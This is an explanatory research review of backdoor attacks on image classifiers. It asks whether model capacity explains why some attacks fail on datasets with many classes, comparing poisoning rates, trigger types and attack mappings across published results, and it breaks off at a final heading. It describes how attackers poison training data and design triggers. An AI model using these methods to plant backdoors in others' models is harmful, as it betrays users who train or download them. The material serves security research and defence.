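# Backdoors in many-class image classifiers: model capacity and competition between tasks

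## What is a backdoor, and what counts as a failed one?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list of classes. During training, a program shows it many labelled pictures and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers fit the labels. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model. The model labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a certain pattern or alteration, called the trigger, it returns the label the attacker chose, called the target class. Research on backdoors in image classifiers goes back to 2017. The concern then, as now, was that attackers could exploit people who train on data they have not checked or who download models trained by strangers.

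Many of these attacks succeed almost every time on datasets with ten classes, but some of them do no better than guessing on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. Researchers often attribute the difference to the model's capacity, meaning the range of functions it can represent. They argue that a network that already has to separate 200 classes has no capacity left to learn a backdoor. Testing that explanation requires being clear about what a network must learn for an attack to work, and what people mean when they report that an attack has failed.

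### One bright pixel, from poisoning to test

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a small example of a backdoor using MNIST, a set of 60,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every normal image. They copied randomly chosen training images, brightened the pixel in each copy and gave the copy a wrong label, so that a 7 with a bright corner might be labelled 8. They then added the copies to the training set and trained a standard network with two convolutional layers on the mixture.

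The pixel was the only thing that distinguished a 7 labelled 7 from a 7 labelled 8, so weights that responded to it gave a smaller training error, even though the training procedure had no explicit step for learning a trigger. Gu and colleagues repeated the attack for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks gave at most 0.09% of triggered images a label other than the attacker's. Some runs needed a different step size or batch size for training to converge.

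They pointed out that an attacker who could choose the architecture would build the backdoor from three networks: one that classifies digits correctly, one that misclassifies them, and one that detects the trigger and picks between the other two. But the user fixes the architecture, so a network designed for one task has to do all three. A single network could do this on MNIST, and the capacity question is whether it still can when the correct-classification task is much larger.

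Three triggers recur in this literature. The BadNets trigger is a patch that overwrites a small fixed block of pixels. The blended trigger, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), faintly mixes a second pattern into the image. The warping trigger, from *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), bends the image slightly along a smooth, fixed field and adds nothing to it.

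### One loss, two tasks

Suppose the attacker has altered a share ρ of all training examples. This share is the poisoning rate. Training minimises the average error over the whole set, clean and poisoned together, and that average splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{main}}(\theta) + \rho\,L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta)$$

θ stands for the weights, and L_main and L_backdoor are the average errors on clean and poisoned examples, respectively. The first term corresponds to the main task, ordinary classification, and the second to the backdoor task, mapping triggered pictures to the attacker's labels. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) divides the loss in the same way but omits the factors 1−ρ and ρ, which come from taking a plain average over all the examples.

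This is why a backdoored model counts as learning two tasks. Both terms depend on the same weights but require different answers for nearly identical pictures. The model may fail to learn both tasks because no setting of θ makes both terms small, which would be a true shortage of capacity, or because such a setting exists but training doesn't reach it. A low success rate alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

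With several triggers, the second term splits into one term per trigger. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, describe training with m triggers as learning one clean task and m backdoor tasks at once. If each trigger gets an equal share of the poisoned data, each backdoor task has a weight of only ρ/m in the average.

### What the attacker controls

A data-only attacker can only alter training examples. Chen and colleagues assumed a particularly weak one, who knew nothing about the model or the rest of the data, and still achieved an attack success rate above 90% on a face recognition system with about 50 poisoned images in a training set of roughly 600,000. A training-controlling attacker also runs the training, so can optimise the trigger and weights together. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks, sorts them by which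 of these two attackers they assume.

If an attacker can only poison the data, the poisoning rate determines how much weight the backdoor term gets in the loss. An attacker who controls training can set that weight directly. In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) multiplied their backdoor term by a constant and found that about 0.8 worked best, which gives the backdoor nearly the same weight as the clean task. A data-only attacker's failure is therefore weaker evidence about the network's capacity than a failure by an attacker who controls training.

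The face recognition result also shows why the poisoning rate is an incomplete description. Fifty images are less than 0.01% of 600,000, yet fifty examples of one pattern were enough. The number of poisoned images per trigger is often more informative. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 1% rate means 1,000 poisoned images if there is one trigger, but only five per trigger if there are 200.

Attackers also differ in what they do to labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives the altered picture a false label, as in the MNIST example. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. The labels then pass a human check, but the model learns the trigger less strongly because the pictures already contain ordinary evidence for their label. This method also limits how many pictures the attacker can poison. Wu, Sun and colleagues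 (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, note that with 200 equally sized classes and one target, the poisoning rate has to stay below 0.5%, because the target class contains only that share of the pictures.

### Which pictures go where

An all-to-one attack uses one trigger to send every image to a single target class. An all-to-all attack also uses one trigger, but sends each class to its own target, usually the next class in the list. If the classes are cat, dog and bird, a cat image with the trigger can only be classified as a dog, so the attacker can't choose the target when using the trigger. In an any-target attack, the attacker can make the model assign any image to any class by choosing the matching trigger.

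| Picture shows | All-to-one (target: bird) | All-to-all | Any-target, "cat" trigger | Any-target, "dog" trigger | Any-target, "bird" trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | bird | dog | cat | dog | bird |
| dog | bird | bird | cat | dog | bird |
| bird | bird | cat | cat | dog | bird |

Each of the last three columns is itself an all-to-one attack. An any-target attack on Tiny-ImageNet with a separate patch for each class amounts to 200 all-to-one attacks in one model, and it must work for 39,800 combinations of true class and false target.

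### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from six datasets. SVHN contains photographed house-number digits, GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and the two CIFAR sets contain small pictures of objects and animals. Tiny-ImageNet is a cut-down version of ImageNet. Chance level is 1 divided by the number of classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Images per class | Image size | Chance level |
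|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 73,257 | about 7,300 (uneven) | 32×32 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 32×32 | 10% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 39,209 | about 910 (uneven) | 32×32 after resizing | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 32×32 | 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 500 | 64×64 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | about 1,280 | varies, often cropped to 224×224 | 0.1% |

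The most common published comparison, between CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, changes much more than the number of classes. Tiny-ImageNet has a tenth as many images per class and four times as many pixels per image. Its main task is also much harder. In *BackdoorBench*, an 18-layer network without any backdoor reaches 93.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57.81% on Tiny-ImageNet. A 3×3 trigger patch covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.2% of a Tiny-ImageNet image, unless the experimenter enlarges it, as Wu, Sun and their co-authors did when they switched to 9×9. More classes don't necessarily make the main task harder, however, since the same kind of network reaches 98.11% on GTSRB, which has 43 classes.

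### Three outcomes that go by the name of failure

Two numbers describe the result of an attack. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test pictures without a trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test pictures that receive the attacker's chosen label. An ASR of about 90% serves as the pass mark in practice, though there is no official one. In 2017, Chen and colleagues gave 90% as an example of a high rate, and the experiments in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) use the lowest poisoning rate that reaches it.

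The ASR tables in *Marksman Backdoor* contain all three kinds of failure on one dataset (Tiny-ImageNet) and one architecture (ResNet-18, an 18-layer network). The failed attacks are all any-target attacks.

A backdoor has failed if its attack success rate (ASR) is near chance. Doan and colleagues gave each of 200 classes its own trigger patch, a method they call PatchMT, and poisoned 10% of the data. The ASR was 0.3%, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

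The usual figure for chance, 1 divided by the number of classes, is often the wrong baseline. Some papers average ASR over the whole test set, including pictures that already belong to the target class, so an accurate model with no backdoor scores almost 10% on CIFAR-10. Others leave those pictures out. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* and measured 0.52% for a clean CIFAR-10 model on pictures with a BadNets patch.

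A model that ignores every trigger outputs the attacker's label only through its ordinary mistakes. For an any-target attack on a model with K classes and accuracy a, this puts the floor for the ASR, averaged over all false targets, at (1−a)/(K−1). Huang and colleagues ran PatchMT on Tiny-ImageNet at a 1% poisoning rate and got a clean accuracy of 58.32%, so the floor is 0.21%. They measured an ASR of 0.23%, which means the 200 patches had almost no effect on the model's answers.

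Some failed backdoors have an **ASR well below 100%** but still above chance. At the same 10% poisoning rate, an any-target version of the warping attack reached 37.6%. That is far too low to be of much use to an attacker, but about 75 times chance, so the model had learned a substantial part of the backdoor task. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) contains a similar case with 20 ImageNet classes and one target. ASR was 30.7% when the trigger had to work on pictures of every other class, and 69.3% when it had to work on only one.

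Averages like this can hide large differences between target classes. On MNIST, an any-target attack with reflections as triggers averaged 34.1% in Doan and colleagues' tests, but the rate for individual target classes ran from 0.6% to 95.4%, so some of those backdoors worked and others were absent. We would expect more similar rates if limited model capacity affected every trigger equally.

A backdoor can reach a high attack success rate but reduce clean accuracy. When Doan and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 50%, PatchMT's attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 95.1%, but clean accuracy fell by 5.2 percentage points, to 52.7%. Whether that is a failure depends on the victim. Gu and colleagues model a user who rejects any network below some minimum accuracy, so the attack fails if accuracy drops below that minimum.

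This third outcome looks most like two tasks competing for limited capacity, and that may be the cause. But poisoned pictures replace clean ones in this set-up, so a 50% rate also halves the clean training data, which alone would lower accuracy. Limited capacity also doesn't easily explain the jump from 0.3% to 95.1%. Both runs used the same architecture, so the near-zero result at 10% cannot have come from a network that was unable to represent 200 patch triggers.

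### The claim to be tested

The capacity explanation is that a network of fixed size can represent only a limited range of functions, and a main task with many classes takes up most of that range. This leaves too little for the backdoor task, so the model either fails to learn it or learns it but performs worse on the main task.

Versions of the claim appear in passing in many papers. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, invoke it for a backdoor that raises a chip's energy use, and *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of triggers, attributes one network's higher ASR to its larger number of neurons. Having many classes is not enough to defeat a backdoor, so a crude version of the claim is false. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), controlled the training of an ImageNet model and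 taught it to label any picture containing a certain pixel pattern as "hen". ASR reached 99% across 1,000 classes, and main-task accuracy stayed at 65.3%.

If capacity is the cause, a larger network should rescue a failed attack when everything else stays the same. The rival explanations predict other remedies:

- **Too few poisoned images per trigger.** More poison should help, with the network unchanged.
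- **A harder backdoor task.** The mapping itself may become more complicated as classes multiply, so an attack with a simpler mapping should succeed on the same dataset.
- **Weak triggers.** A larger or more distinctive trigger should be enough.
- **Conflict during training.** Weights that serve both tasks exist, but the updates for one task undo progress on the other, so a different training procedure should find them.

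## Do attacks with a single target class fail more often when there are many classes?

Attacks that aim to give every triggered image the same label usually don't fail more often when there are many classes. If the attacker can poison a few per cent of the training data, they work about as well with 200 classes as with ten. At poisoning rates below about 1%, small patches are less effective on datasets with more classes, while triggers that cover the whole image often remain as effective. Clean-label attacks have a separate problem, because the target class may not contain enough images to poison.

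### Ten classes and 200 side by side

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification*, tested four all-to-one attacks on several datasets: the BadNets patch, the warping trigger, a poisoning attack that selects its images instead of drawing them at random, and a new attack of their own. The new attack starts from a clean model and retrains only the output layer. It searches the network's internal representation for points between classes and labels those near the target class as the target, which expands the target's region to include them. The attacker then alters images so that their representations fall in the added part of that region.

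| Attack (ASR, %) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | GTSRB (43) | Tiny-ImageNet (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99 | 95 | 98 |
| Warping | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Selected poison | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Output layer only | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The output-layer attack's success rate drops the most from CIFAR-10 to Tiny-ImageNet, by six percentage points, but even it stays above the usual 90% pass mark. Clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was between 63% and 65% in all four cases.

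BackdoorBench is broader. For the 2024 version, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks on four datasets and four architectures, at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. The 2022 edition isolates the effect of the dataset most clearly. In the *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, Wu, Chen and colleagues compared eight attacks across datasets, keeping the network (an 18-layer PreAct-ResNet) and the poisoning rate (5%) fixed. They showed the Tiny-ImageNet results in bar charts and put the exact values on the project's online leaderboard.

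The blended attack varied least across datasets, and BadNets varied most. BadNets was weaker on GTSRB and CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but recovered strongly on Tiny-ImageNet, where the experimenters had enlarged the patch. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, so if the number of classes had caused the drop on CIFAR-100, BadNets should have been weaker still on Tiny-ImageNet, yet a bigger patch was enough to reverse the trend. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to GTSRB and CIFAR-100 being more complex than CIFAR-10. That is plausible for CIFAR-100 but odd for GTSRB, because a clean network of this type is more accurate on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10.

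In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues did find one measure that follows the order of class count exactly, which is how fully triggered pictures regain their correct labels after a defence removes the backdoor. Recovery was most complete on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They reason that the correct label is harder to recover when there are more candidates. This result concerns the removal of backdoors that already work, so it doesn't show whether attacks fail more often when there are more classes.

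### Below 1%, the kind of trigger matters

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, measured how well attacks work at low poisoning rates on three datasets, always with a 34-layer ResNet as the victim. The table below gives their averages over three runs with randomly chosen poisoned images. The watermark is a pattern that the attacker optimises to activate chosen neurons. SSBA hides a text string in each image, so the pixel changes differ between images. The CIFAR-10 poisoning rates were 0.216%, 0.432% and 0.864%, slightly higher than the column headings.

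| Trigger (ASR, %) | Dataset | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | CIFAR-10 | 62.6 | 81.7 | – | 89.2 | – |
| | CIFAR-100 | 8.1 | 36.7 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 64.8 |
| | Tiny-ImageNet | 4.9 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 48.9 | 60.5 |
| Watermark | CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 95.0 | – | 98.3 | – |
| | CIFAR-100 | 39.4 | 68.6 | 82.1 | 88.1 | 91.2 |
| | Tiny-ImageNet | 6.8 | 28.6 | 61.1 | 74.2 | 80.7 |
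| Blended | CIFAR-10 | 50.7 | 75.7 | – | 89.5 | – |
| | CIFAR-100 | 37.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| | Tiny-ImageNet | 66.7 | 78.8 | 84.9 | 87.8 | 90.0 |
| SSBA | CIFAR-10 | 2.1 | 20.3 | – | 60.4 | – |
| | CIFAR-100 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 18.7 | 31.6 | 43.4 |
| | Tiny-ImageNet | 34.3 | 60.1 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 85.7 |

The patch and the watermark fit the popular view fairly well. At 0.2%, the patch works on most CIFAR-10 pictures but almost no Tiny-ImageNet pictures. Its success rate on Tiny-ImageNet averaged 4.9%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points between runs, so the model probably learned the backdoor partly in some runs and not at all in others.

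Blended and SSBA were both stronger on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-100 at every poisoning rate. At a rate of 0.2%, SSBA's attack success rate was 34.3% with 200 classes but only 2.1% with ten. If separating 200 classes had used up the network's capacity, these triggers should have been weaker too, because the network and the main task were the same as for the patch.

The number of poisoned images doesn't explain the pattern. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many training images as CIFAR-100, so the same poisoning rate gives the attacker twice as many poisoned images. But with about 200 poisoned images on each dataset, SSBA reached 34.3% on Tiny-ImageNet and 7.5% on CIFAR-100, while the patch reached 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet and 36.7% on CIFAR-100.

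Image size may be the better explanation. Wu and colleagues' BackdoorBench classes BadNets and the attack behind the watermark as local, meaning they change one part of the picture, and Blended and SSBA as global. A global pattern can change four times as many pixels in a Tiny-ImageNet picture as in a CIFAR picture. A local pattern covers a smaller share of the larger picture unless someone enlarges it.

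Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted a better way to choose which images to poison. They trained a smaller surrogate network on poisoned data for 15 rounds. After each round, they measured how much worse the surrogate did on the triggered version of each image with the target label than on the clean version with the true label. They then poisoned the images with the largest gaps in each class for the next round. The idea is that a model that learns the backdoor from hard examples will also apply it to easy ones.

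On Tiny-ImageNet, this raised the blended attack's success rate from 66.7% to 82.8% at a 0.2% poisoning rate, and the watermark attack's from 28.6% to 48.3% at 0.4%. The patch attack barely improved, from 60.5% to 61.2% at 1%. The victim network and the number of poisoned images stayed the same, so the network's capacity can't have been what held the blended and watermark attacks to their lower success rates under random selection.

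### The same rate can mean 50 images or 1,281

An attack can almost always fail even when there are few classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the BackdoorBench supplement reports a 1.23% success rate for the BadNets patch at a 0.1% poisoning rate. The success rate rose to 50.06% at 0.5% poisoning, 74.73% at 1% and 95.03% at 10%.

Wu and colleagues also ran the attack on ImageNet at 0.1%, with the same kind of network. There are 100 times as many classes, and the patch did far better:

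| At a 0.1% rate | Classes | Poisoned images | BadNets ASR | Blended ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50 | 1.23% | 56.11% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,281 | 75.86% | 98.59% |

The obvious difference is that 0.1% of ImageNet is about 25 times as many pictures. Wu and colleagues kept the rate this low because a higher one would have given the target class many more poisoned pictures than clean ones. Clean accuracy was about 69.2%, against a published baseline of 72.33%. The patch also had more effect than the ASR alone shows. The model classified only 0.33% of patched pictures correctly, so nearly all those that missed the target class were assigned to another wrong class.

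Counting poisoned images instead of using percentages doesn't make attacks fully comparable either. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set, so the number of poisoned images varied too. They found no consistent trend across four poisoning attacks, two of them backdoors. They advise against comparing attacks on datasets of different sizes just because the percentages match.

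### What a 2026 comparison adds

*DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) compares seven poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The paper's own attack, also called DSA, trains a generator that makes a different faint change to each picture, altering each pixel by at most 4/255. Among the others, BppAttack reduces the number of colours, WaveAttack hides its trigger in fine detail, and Adaptive-Blend is a variant of the blended attack.

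| Attack (ASR, %) | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | CIFAR-10, 1% | CIFAR-10, 5% | Tiny-ImageNet, 0.5% | Tiny-ImageNet, 1% | Tiny-ImageNet, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blended | 92.0 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| SSBA | 48.3 | 84.1 | 98.1 | 50.2 | 86.3 | 99.9 |
| BppAttack | 5.1 | 12.8 | 98.3 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 93.4 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
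| WaveAttack | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 93.6 |
| DSA | 97.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The table shows very similar results for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Attacks that do poorly at low poisoning rates on Tiny-ImageNet also do poorly on CIFAR-10. BppAttack does worst, perhaps because it is designed for an attacker who controls training. WaveAttack's success rate is six to nine points lower on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but still above 90%.

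However, Wang and colleagues used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and Swin-L, a much larger transformer, on Tiny-ImageNet. The larger network could be offsetting a drop in attack success caused by the greater number of classes. Their GTSRB runs are a fairer comparison with CIFAR-10 because they also used ResNet-18. On GTSRB, with 43 classes and a 0.5% poisoning rate, SSBA's attack success rate was 86.2%, well above its 48.3% on CIFAR-10, and BadNets reached 99.0%.

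The theory behind DSA also helps with the capacity question. Write p(x) for how common a picture x is among clean pictures, q(x) for how common it is among triggered ones, and m(x) for the probability that an ideal clean classifier would give x the target label. An ideal classifier trained on data with poisoning rate ρ then withholds the target label with probability

$$1-m_{\text{poisoned}}(x)=\bigl(1-m(x)\bigr)\,\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x)+\rho\,q(x)}$$

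Suppose a picture with the trigger is 1,000 times as common among triggered pictures as among clean ones. At a 1% poisoning rate, the fraction of such pictures that are clean is about 0.09, so the classifier gives the target label a probability of at least 91%. At a 0.1% rate, the fraction is 0.5. DSA makes this fraction small by pushing triggered pictures to where clean ones are rare.

The number of classes doesn't appear in this formula. Extra classes could still alter m(x), but they don't make a single-target backdoor intrinsically harder to learn. The formula assumes a perfect classifier, so a real one could still run short of capacity. It implies that any added difficulty from having more classes must come from limited data, training or the network itself.

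### Clean-label attackers run out of pictures

Clean-label attackers can only poison pictures from the target class, so their poisoning rate can't exceed 1/K when there are K equally sized classes. The limit is 5,000 pictures (10%) on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 500 (1%) on CIFAR-100, and 500 (0.5%) on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. These limits apply whatever network the victim trains.

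A dirty-label attacker avoids this problem by poisoning images from other classes. To poison 500 Tiny-ImageNet images, the attacker could take two or three from each of the 199 other classes, and more if needed. In the runs by Zhu and colleagues, the blended attack succeeded 78.8% of the time with two poisoned images per class and 84.9% with three.

Because of this limit, Zhu and colleagues' results for SIG, a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, can mislead a reader into thinking that doubling the number of classes helped the attack. At a 1% rate, SIG reached 44.0% on CIFAR-100 and 92.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. But the CIFAR-100 attack was clean-label and used 495 of the 500 pictures in the target class. The Tiny-ImageNet attack needed 995 pictures, more than any class contains, and was run as a dirty-label attack.

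Poisoning the whole target class can also lower clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, which for a clean-label attack means every picture in the target class. Two clean-label attacks had high success rates (99.84% and 92.60%), but clean accuracy fell from 96.56% to about 87%, a loss roughly equal to one class in ten. The model probably got most target-class pictures wrong at test time because it never saw one without the trigger during training. Readers could easily mistake this loss for two tasks competing for capacity.

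Clean-label attacks can also fail with ten classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two of them under the same rules, which let each pixel in a poisoned image change by at most 8/255. They trained networks from scratch and checked whether one randomly chosen image with the trigger received the attacker's label.

On Tiny-ImageNet, with 250 poisoned images, neither attack succeeded in any of 25 trials. That is a small sample, and an attack with a 10% success rate would have about a 7% chance of failing in all 25. On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images, the success rates were 1.0% and 2.7%. One of these attacks had reached 86% on CIFAR-10 when Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated its original test, also with 500 poisoned images. The original test allowed changes twice as large, used a different network and left out data augmentation, the random crops and flips normally applied to training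 images. Those choices moved the success rate from 86% to below 3% with no change in the number of classes.

### Comparisons that mislead

Laboratories get very different results for nominally the same attack. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of about 0.5%, Wu and colleagues report a success rate of 50%, Zhu and colleagues 82% and Wang and colleagues 100%. That range is as wide as many of the gaps that researchers attribute to class count, so comparing a CIFAR-10 figure from one paper with a Tiny-ImageNet figure from another gives very weak evidence that class count matters.

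Trigger size is one likely source of such differences. In the BackdoorBench supplement, a one-pixel patch reached 64.6% on CIFAR-10, a 3×3 patch 95.0% and a 5×5 patch 97.9%. The one-pixel patch reached 92.3% on GTSRB. Wu and colleagues noticed that models learn the BadNets patch unusually slowly, and suspect that such a small patch isn't very robust to data augmentation.

The share of a picture that the trigger covers depends on whether the trigger is added before or after the picture is enlarged. For their vision transformer, Wu and colleagues added the trigger to the 32×32 picture and then enlarged the result to 224×224, so a 3×3 patch still covered 0.9% of it. Adding the same patch after enlargement would cover less than 0.02%. Picture size can also vary between papers that use the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues used GTSRB pictures at 64×64 instead of the more common 32×32, and the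 BackdoorBench paper also lists CIFAR-100 at 64×64, though that may be a misprint.

Pretrained weights are harder to spot. The Swin-L models in the 2026 comparison were about 83% accurate on Tiny-ImageNet, against 58% for BackdoorBench's small ResNet. A gap that large suggests Swin-L was pretrained on a bigger dataset. If so, it had much less of the main task left to learn, and the experiment is weak evidence about a network that has to learn both tasks from scratch.

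Experiments on "Tiny-ImageNet" may not use all 200 classes at once. For their transfer-learning tests, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on the first 100 classes and then fine-tuned them on the other 100. Someone could use only ten classes and keep the name, so readers may want to check how many labels the model can output. Surprisingly high clean accuracy from a small network is a warning sign that the experiment used fewer classes.

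Training time and class balance can also differ between datasets. BackdoorBench trains for 200 passes through the data on Tiny-ImageNet, 100 on the CIFAR sets and 50 on GTSRB, so training uses each poisoned picture four times as often on Tiny-ImageNet as on GTSRB. GTSRB's classes also vary in size, so the number of pictures a clean-label attacker can poison there depends on the target class. BackdoorBench and Wang and colleagues always target class 0, so their GTSRB results partly depend on how many pictures that class has.

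### What extra classes cost the attacker

Zhu and colleagues' comparison of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 avoids most of these problems. The two datasets have images of the same size and equally large training sets, and the experiments used the same network and nearly the same number of poisoned images. All four dirty-label triggers were weaker with 100 classes. This is the best evidence here that single-target attacks get harder as classes are added, although CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many images per class and a harder main task.

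Adding more poisoned images made up for much of the difference. To reach about 60% success with the BadNets patch, Zhu and colleagues needed 108 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, 396 on CIFAR-100 and 995 on Tiny-ImageNet. The number did not rise steadily for the blended attack, which passed 65% with 297 images on CIFAR-100 and only 199 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Attacks with a single target class can succeed when there are many classes, but small patches need more poisoned images, and an attacker who can't supply them will fail. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the patch had almost no effect on ResNet-34, but at 1% it worked on most pictures, so the near-zero results don't mark the limit of what that network can represent. A larger network might learn the patch from fewer images, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test this, since they used ResNet-34 as the victim in all of these runs.

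## Why is it harder to send each class to a different target?

In an all-to-one attack, the network can ignore everything in a picture except the trigger. If the target depends on the picture's true class, the network also has to recognise that class, which it gets wrong about as often as it does on ordinary pictures. The ASR of an all-to-all attack therefore rarely rises much above clean accuracy, which is about 94% for a typical CIFAR-10 model but only about 59% for a small network on Tiny-ImageNet. The attacker also needs more poisoned images, because the network has to learn each class's target from poisoned examples of that class.

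### A ceiling set by ordinary mistakes

The usual all-to-all attack shifts each class to the next one in the dataset's list. CIFAR-10 lists cat, deer, dog and frog in that order, so the attack turns a triggered cat into a deer and a triggered dog into a frog. If the network detects the trigger on a cat but misclassifies the cat as a dog, it outputs "frog" and the attack fails. The same error would make no difference in an all-to-one attack, where every triggered image has the same target.

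Let d be the share of triggered pictures in which the network responds to the trigger, and r its accuracy at recognising the true class in those pictures. If every class has its own target, then, leaving aside a few lucky mistakes,

$$\text{ASR} \approx d \times r$$

Since d can't exceed 1, ASR can't be much higher than r. If the trigger leaves most of the picture visible, r should be close to the clean accuracy, a. Even if the network detected the trigger every time, ASR would then reach only about 94% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on Tiny-ImageNet.

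An attacker can also use fewer targets than classes, by giving a whole group of classes the same target. Confusing two classes in one group then does no harm. If w is the share of the network's mistakes that stay inside the correct group, the ceiling becomes

$$a + (1-a)\,w$$

The all-to-one case has a single group, so w is 1 and the ceiling is 100%. With one class per group, w is 0 and the ceiling is a.

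### How well the ceiling fits

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) provide the clearest check in *LIRA*. Their attacker controls training and trains a second network to add a different faint change to each picture. They also ran the warping attack for comparison, and used ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy (%) | Warping, all-to-all ASR (%) | LIRA, all-to-all ASR (%) | LIRA, all-to-one ASR (%) |
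|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 58 | 58 | 59 | 100 |

LIRA's all-to-all ASR on Tiny-ImageNet is 41 percentage points below its all-to-one ASR, but almost equal to its clean accuracy. Too little poison is unlikely to explain the gap, since the clean and backdoor losses had equal weight and training ran for 1,000 passes through the data, according to the *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*.

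The number of classes matters much less than how accurately the model classifies them. GTSRB has 43 classes, but its all-to-all results are close to 100% because networks classify traffic signs accurately. For CelebA, a set of face photographs, Nguyen and Tran combined three yes-or-no facial attributes into just eight classes, but their network's clean accuracy was about 79%. The warping attack's ASR was 99.33% with one target and 78.58% in the all-to-all version. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), which also varies the trigger from picture to picture, reports all-to-all success rates about one point below clean accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

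This may be why some researchers avoid all-to-all attacks on harder datasets. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) evaluates them only on GTSRB because they were too unstable on the other datasets.

### Ways around the ceiling

The ceiling is only approximate. Clean accuracy measures how well the network recognises ordinary pictures, whereas r concerns triggered ones, in which the trigger may hide part of the object. The network can also learn to map features directly to targets without first identifying the source class, which may succeed on some pictures that it misclassifies without the trigger.

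An attacker who knows the true class can also put information about the target into the trigger. *Impart* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this by training a surrogate network, a stand-in for the victim, and changing each picture slightly so that the surrogate detected features of the intended target. The altered picture then contained evidence for the target, so the victim no longer depended entirely on recognising the source class.

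On Tiny-ImageNet, their all-to-all ASR was 74.09%, with a clean accuracy of 59.28%. On CIFAR-100, their all-to-all ASR ranged from 77.07% to 92.94%, depending on the surrogate. The warping trigger and BppAttack stayed near 74%, just below the clean model's accuracy of 76.19%. With only one target, those two attacks reached 99.56% and 100% on CIFAR-100.

The network that Zhao and colleagues attacked had learned to use the target features as a trigger. Without poisoned training, the changes to the pictures produced the intended label for only 2.86% of CIFAR-100 pictures.

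LIRA's generator trains together with the classifier, but it receives only the picture, without its true label. It would therefore have to recognise the source class before it could encode the right target. That would explain why LIRA stays at the ceiling while Impart exceeds it.

### Each link needs its own examples

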